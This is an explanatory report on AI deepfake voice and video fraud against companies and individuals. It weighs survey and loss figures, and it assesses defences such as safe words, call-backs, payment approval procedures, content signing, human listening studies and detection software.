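*Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports survey results on how often companies face this kind of fraud, which a few spectacular cases can't show. The research and advisory company Gartner asked chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security, about the previous 12 months. Of those surveyed, 41% said criminals had tried to deceive an employee with a deepfake in a phone call, and 36% said the same of video calls. Fraudulent email was still far more widespread, at 79%.

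The Swiss NCSC, by contrast, said in August 2026 that it was receiving only a small number of reports of attempted scams with cloned voices or interactive video, which it called "isolated cases". It knew of a few frauds in which criminals had used a deepfake of the boss in a video conference, and said these were still rare but likely to become more common.

The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile because Gartner counted companies, while the NCSC counted reports. A security chief answers yes whether the company had one such call in a year or a hundred. If attempts were spread at random, about 53 a year among 100 companies would be enough for 41 of them to have at least one. The survey result is therefore compatible with a low number of attempts per company.

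Companies will never report many of those attempts to the authorities. An employee who hangs up on a suspicious caller may tell the security department, but the company has little reason to file a report because it lost nothing. A company that did lose money may prefer to keep quiet. Security chiefs also tend to work for larger organisations, which have more money to steal and more recordings of their leaders online, while a national centre also receives reports from small firms and private individuals.

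Deepfakes are also hard to identify. A security chief may mistakenly label a call a deepfake because the voice sounded right, while a successful fake may pass for an ordinary phone call. The NCSC admits that it often can't tell. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. SC Media UK's *Beware of the fakes* reports that a 2025 Gartner survey found almost two in three organisations had faced a deepfake attack. The later 41% figure doesn't show that attacks have declined, because it covers only phone calls.

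Loss estimates vary even more. Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026), a commentary by a communications adviser, puts the cost of deepfake fraud to US companies at $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $360 million the year before. The FBI recorded $893 million in losses that year from AI-related crime of every kind, including crimes against individuals. The FBI's figure is probably too low, for the reasons the $129 million case illustrates, but it comes from recorded complaints. The $1.1 billion figure is better treated as a rough guess.

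Hyppönen's January 2024 forecast that deepfakes would soon be a problem was accurate for companies with large sums to lose. He also expected scams with convincing deepfakes to multiply quickly, which is harder to confirm. The NCSC says such scams are rare in Switzerland because live video fakes still take manual work and expensive models, so criminals save them for targets who might pay a lot. It expects the fakes to spread as cheaper models improve.

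## What defences does he recommend, and do they work?

Most of Hyppönen's advice on deepfakes amounts to not accepting a face or a voice as proof of identity. Tests of human listeners and detection software in 2025 and 2026 support this advice. But nobody appears to have run a trial to see whether his best-known recommendation, the safe word, prevents losses.

### The safe word

Hyppönen told TNW in January 2024 that families and colleagues should agree on a secret safe word. If someone on a call asks for money or a confidential document, the person at the other end asks for the word before doing anything. They need to choose it in advance because they can't safely agree on a secret with a caller they already doubt. Hyppönen admitted that the idea sounded "a little bit ridiculous" but called it "very cheap insurance" against the day when deepfake fraud became common.

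The method works because cloning software copies how a person sounds in recordings, and a criminal can't learn the family's word from recordings in which nobody says it. Better fakes therefore don't weaken the method, since even a perfect copy of a daughter's voice doesn't reveal the word.

A safe word can fail because of the people who use it. A parent may forget the word, or forgive a sobbing "child" for forgetting it. A criminal may find it in a hacked email account, or phone the real daughter in her mother's cloned voice and ask for it. The most likely failure is probably that a frightened person never asks for the word. *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, a guide from the American non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, recommends sharing the word in person or through an encrypted channel, using a different one for each group, and replacing it if anyone posts a hint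 online. It also suggests practising, perhaps as a game. The German research network DFN (2025) advises people to ask for the word routinely, for example when their team sends an urgent email. This builds the habit, but anyone who has broken into the team's mailbox will see the answer.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance promises that a safe word can stop AI scams "in their tracks" but cites no trial. The nearest research is *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), which is based on focus groups about how older people protect themselves and how grandchildren might help. Focus groups can show what people would be willing to do, but not whether it saves them money.

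### Ferrari's book question

People who have no safe word can ask something only the real person would know. A Ferrari executive did this in July 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. He had received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, with a profile picture of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, in front of the company logo. The sender described a big acquisition, pressed him to sign a non-disclosure agreement at once, and claimed that Italy's market regulator and stock exchange already knew about the deal.

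In a follow-up call, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed small inconsistencies in tone. When he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

Unlike a safe word, the question needed no preparation. The answer was also recent and personal, so a criminal was unlikely to find it online, as he might find the name of a pet or a school. But if Vigna had recommended the book by email, someone with access to the mailbox could have looked it up.

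The executive could probably also have exposed the fake by hanging up and ringing Vigna on a number he already had. A call-back needs no shared secret, and it works even against a criminal who has read every email the two men exchanged. The number must come from the employee's own records, because scammers can make a false number appear on the screen. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises hanging up even if the caller begs the person to stay on the line. It also suggests switching to video, reasoning that a scammer is less likely to have both a fake voice and a fake video ready. Since the Arup fraud, switching to video is a poor test, and the Alliance's guide also recommends asking for the safe word on video.

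The Ferrari case is one success, but the executive was suspicious before he asked anything. It shows that a good question can expose an impostor if someone is doubtful enough to ask it.

### A procedure for the few who can pay

Hyppönen saw no technical fix for a faked call from the boss, but he thought companies could manage the problem by training the few employees who can move money. He told Forcepoint in 2023 that once those employees understood how criminals carry out such frauds, they would "know how to follow a procedure".

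He didn't spell out the procedure in that interview, but others have suggested parts of one. In his World Economic Forum article, Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, lists call-backs to already verified numbers, compulsory delays for large transfers, and decision trees for risky situations. He also reports that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network has issued guidance on stricter verification. Requiring a second person to approve large payments is an ordinary accounting control that predates deepfakes.

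How these defences are carried out matters more than which ones are on the list. The second approver has to check the request independently, because a colleague who merely trusts the first employee's account of the call adds no protection. The rules should cover new bank details and new clients as well as payments, since a fraud may begin with a false entry in a database. A call-back must go to the person who supposedly gave the order. In the $129 million case, the fake chief executive referred employees to a fake lawyer, who would have confirmed the order.

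Fraudsters also prepare excuses for skipping the checks, such as claiming that the boss can't come to the phone. The procedure must therefore require the payment to wait until someone reaches the boss. It also needs a rule that no instruction may be kept secret from the second approver, which would have defeated the "insider list" trick.

Deference to rank is harder to fix with a rule. Işık (2026), a professor at the business school IMD, argues that deepfakes succeed partly because organisations teach people to respond quickly to senior authority. She writes that staff need explicit permission to slow down and an assurance that checking won't damage their careers. She also recommends rehearsing an urgent call from a fake executive, because few companies have tested their plans that way. She credits Ferrari's escape to a culture that encouraged caution. That is plausible, but a single incident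 isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of the company's culture from that of one executive's good judgement.

### Signed interviews

Hyppönen thought there was an easy technical step against fakes of public figures. He suggested to Forcepoint that media companies publish the digitally signed source material of their interviews on a server. To sign a video, a broadcaster's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and seals it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the broadcaster sealed the fingerprint and that it still matches the file. If someone alters even one frame, the check fails.

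Hyppönen didn't expect many viewers to do this, but one doubter who compared a suspicious clip with the original could "blow the whistle" for everyone else. The plan suits real interviews that someone has cut or altered. It's weaker against an invented appearance, such as the fake Musk's cryptocurrency giveaway, because there is no original to compare. The doubter can only point out that no broadcaster has published one.

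The main standard today comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It puts the signed record inside the file, so a viewer doesn't have to search for the original. The record can list the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. But social media sites often strip such records from uploads, and a screen recording loses them, whereas Hyppönen's server copy would remain. In either system, a missing signature proves little as long as most genuine videos have none. The EU's AI Act instead requires technical marking of AI-generated content, but fraudsters who run their own software can leave the mark out.

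None of this helps a finance clerk on the phone, because a private call has no published original to compare it with and the clerk must decide who is speaking during the call. Research on authenticating callers over live audio, such as *CallShield* (2026), could eventually provide the technical solution that Hyppönen said was missing.

### Can people recognise a fake?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, published in March 2025, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. One group of listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they weren't simply answering "same" to everything. A second group judged whether single clips were real or artificial, and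 did only moderately better than chance.

The largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent five-second videos of someone speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators.

| Study | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips recognised |
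|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong, 138 speech systems | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Shykula and colleagues, generated video | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every column. Müller and Choong's players did worse than their average for fakes when the fakes came from commercial services, recognising only 61.3% of them.

Most listeners in such studies don't know the speakers, but one experiment suggests that knowing a voice doesn't make people better at detecting a clone of it. In its review of 12 listening studies, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the cloned voice of a university professor familiar to the participants. They recognised the clone only 37% of the time.

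Scam scripts don't make fake voices easier to detect either. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, half of them read by software. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, often with moderate or high confidence. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the software could reproduce. The exact score means little because the study was small and used only four voices, none of them clones of a particular person.

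Practice helps slightly. Müller and Choong's players got immediate feedback, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. After about 20 rounds it stopped improving. Results from earlier studies conflict on whether training is worthwhile.

Hyppönen wanted finance staff to recognise the criminals' tricks and follow a procedure, whereas these experiments tested training people to hear the difference between real and fake voices. None of them measured whether trained employees ring back before they pay. The best evidence for his approach is indirect. People are so bad at detecting fake voices by ear that a company needs a rule that doesn't depend on it.

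Müller and Choong also found that people had become more likely to mistake a real voice for a fake. Between 2021 and 2026, players' accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. Repeated warnings about deepfakes could make this worse and lead staff to distrust calls from their real finance chief. A safe word or a call-back helps here too, because it lets the genuine caller prove who they are.

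### Detection software

Hyppönen told Forcepoint that companies could try to build AI that spots deepfakes, but that it was "pretty hard to actually do". Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on their new videos. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older type of face-swap and talking-face video, but only between 44% and 70% on the new videos.

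All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while the new clips were entirely synthetic. The test therefore shows how poorly an outdated detector can perform, but it is weaker evidence about detectors that are constantly updated. Commercial products do better, but in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test on fakes that had circulated online, none reached 90% accuracy. Colman, who sells real-time detection systems, writes that such systems achieve 94% to 96% "under optimal conditions", which criminals have no reason to provide.

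Phone lines also make detection harder because they compress sound and discard some of the detail that detectors use. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested one fairly simple detector at the setting where it misses fakes and flags real voices at the same rate. That error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from what the detector had been trained on.

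Researchers have also paid little attention to live calls. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) sorted 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. About 71% concerned videos of public figures, and 28.5% concerned audio, nearly all of it prerecorded. None dealt mainly with live fraud, though Raza's keyword search found few papers from security conferences and may have missed some that did.

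Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time on their clips. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a company is a deepfake, and a detector is that accurate on both real and fake calls. It would flag about 580 genuine calls for each fake it caught, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. It would also miss a human mimic, because it checks whether software made the voice, not who is speaking.

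Detection can still be useful as one warning among several. In June 2026, Hyppönen's former employer F-Secure (2026) and the Italian firm IdentifAI launched a consumer product that checks images, video and voices. The launch doesn't refute Hyppönen, who had only called detection hard, but a sensible buyer would ask how well the product works on compressed calls and newly released voice tools.

### Open and closed models

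Hyppönen thought AI companies could provide another defence. His team had found three computer worms that used OpenAI's GPT to rewrite their code each time they spread. He told TNW that OpenAI could block the worms because they depended on its service. If criminals could download the model and run it themselves, he said, OpenAI "couldn't blacklist you anymore". He considered the ability to block users a benefit of closed models, which customers can use only through the maker's servers.

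He was unhappy with this conclusion. "I love open source", he told heise online a few months later, but he saw no way to stop people who have the code from removing its restrictions. He suggested a hybrid, in which users could change most of a model while the safeguards ran on an online system, but immediately doubted that it would work or that anyone would be happy with it. He thought regulation might be necessary.

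There is a good case for open models. A hospital or bank can run one without sending confidential data to another company, small firms can adapt one cheaply, and outsiders can examine how it behaves. Open models also help defenders. Shykula and colleagues used three of them to make 1,626 test videos and documented the settings so that others can repeat the work. The owner of a closed model may change or withdraw it at any time.

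Events since 2024 support only part of Hyppönen's view. Criminals would still rather trick commercial language models into helping them than build their own, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025 by the security company Trend Micro. The scam workers who used ChatGPT every day were customers of a closed provider that could have cut them off. But a provider can ban only the abuse it notices, and a scammer's request to make a message sound warmer looks like anybody else's.

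His worry about open tools has come true for voices. SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026) reports that software for changing a speaker's voice during a call is free to download, and no company can withdraw the copies people already have. Closed services still seem to make the most convincing fakes. They produced the voices that Müller and Choong's players found hardest to recognise, and closed video generators lead in the August 2026 viewer ratings that Shykula and colleagues cite. The gap is modest, since the ratings imply that viewers would prefer the best closed generator in the test to the best open one about 64% of the time. A banned criminal can therefore carry on with open tools, with some loss of quality and convenience.

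### When the victim has never met the caller

The safe word, the personal question and the call-back can only work when the scammer is impersonating a real person the victim knows. In a deep scam, the "girlfriend" or "investment adviser" is invented. The scammer can agree on a safe word with the victim and give it correctly every time, and a call-back reaches the scammer. Signed interviews don't help either, because an invented person has never given one.

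At home, a better equivalent of the company's second approver is a friend or relative who hears about a large payment before it is sent. The older adults in the 2025 focus groups already relied on people around them to recognise scams. Romance scammers try to keep the relationship secret for this reason, so the habit of telling someone about large payments has to exist before the romance starts.

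Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can also act without the victim's cooperation. *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* (Arntz, 2026) describes how Coinbase stopped most of the payments its customers tried to make to the fake giveaway. *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of British victims paid within 30 minutes, so a compulsory delay might save other victims. A delay would do much less against romance scams, because someone who has been in love for three months will still want to pay the next day.

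Closed AI providers may also have their best chance of catching scammers when the scam is automated on a large scale. A single call with a cloned voice gives them little to notice, but a program that sends romance-scam messages to 10,000 people through one account is conspicuous. A careful gang would spread the work over many accounts or switch to an open model, which would add some cost per victim.
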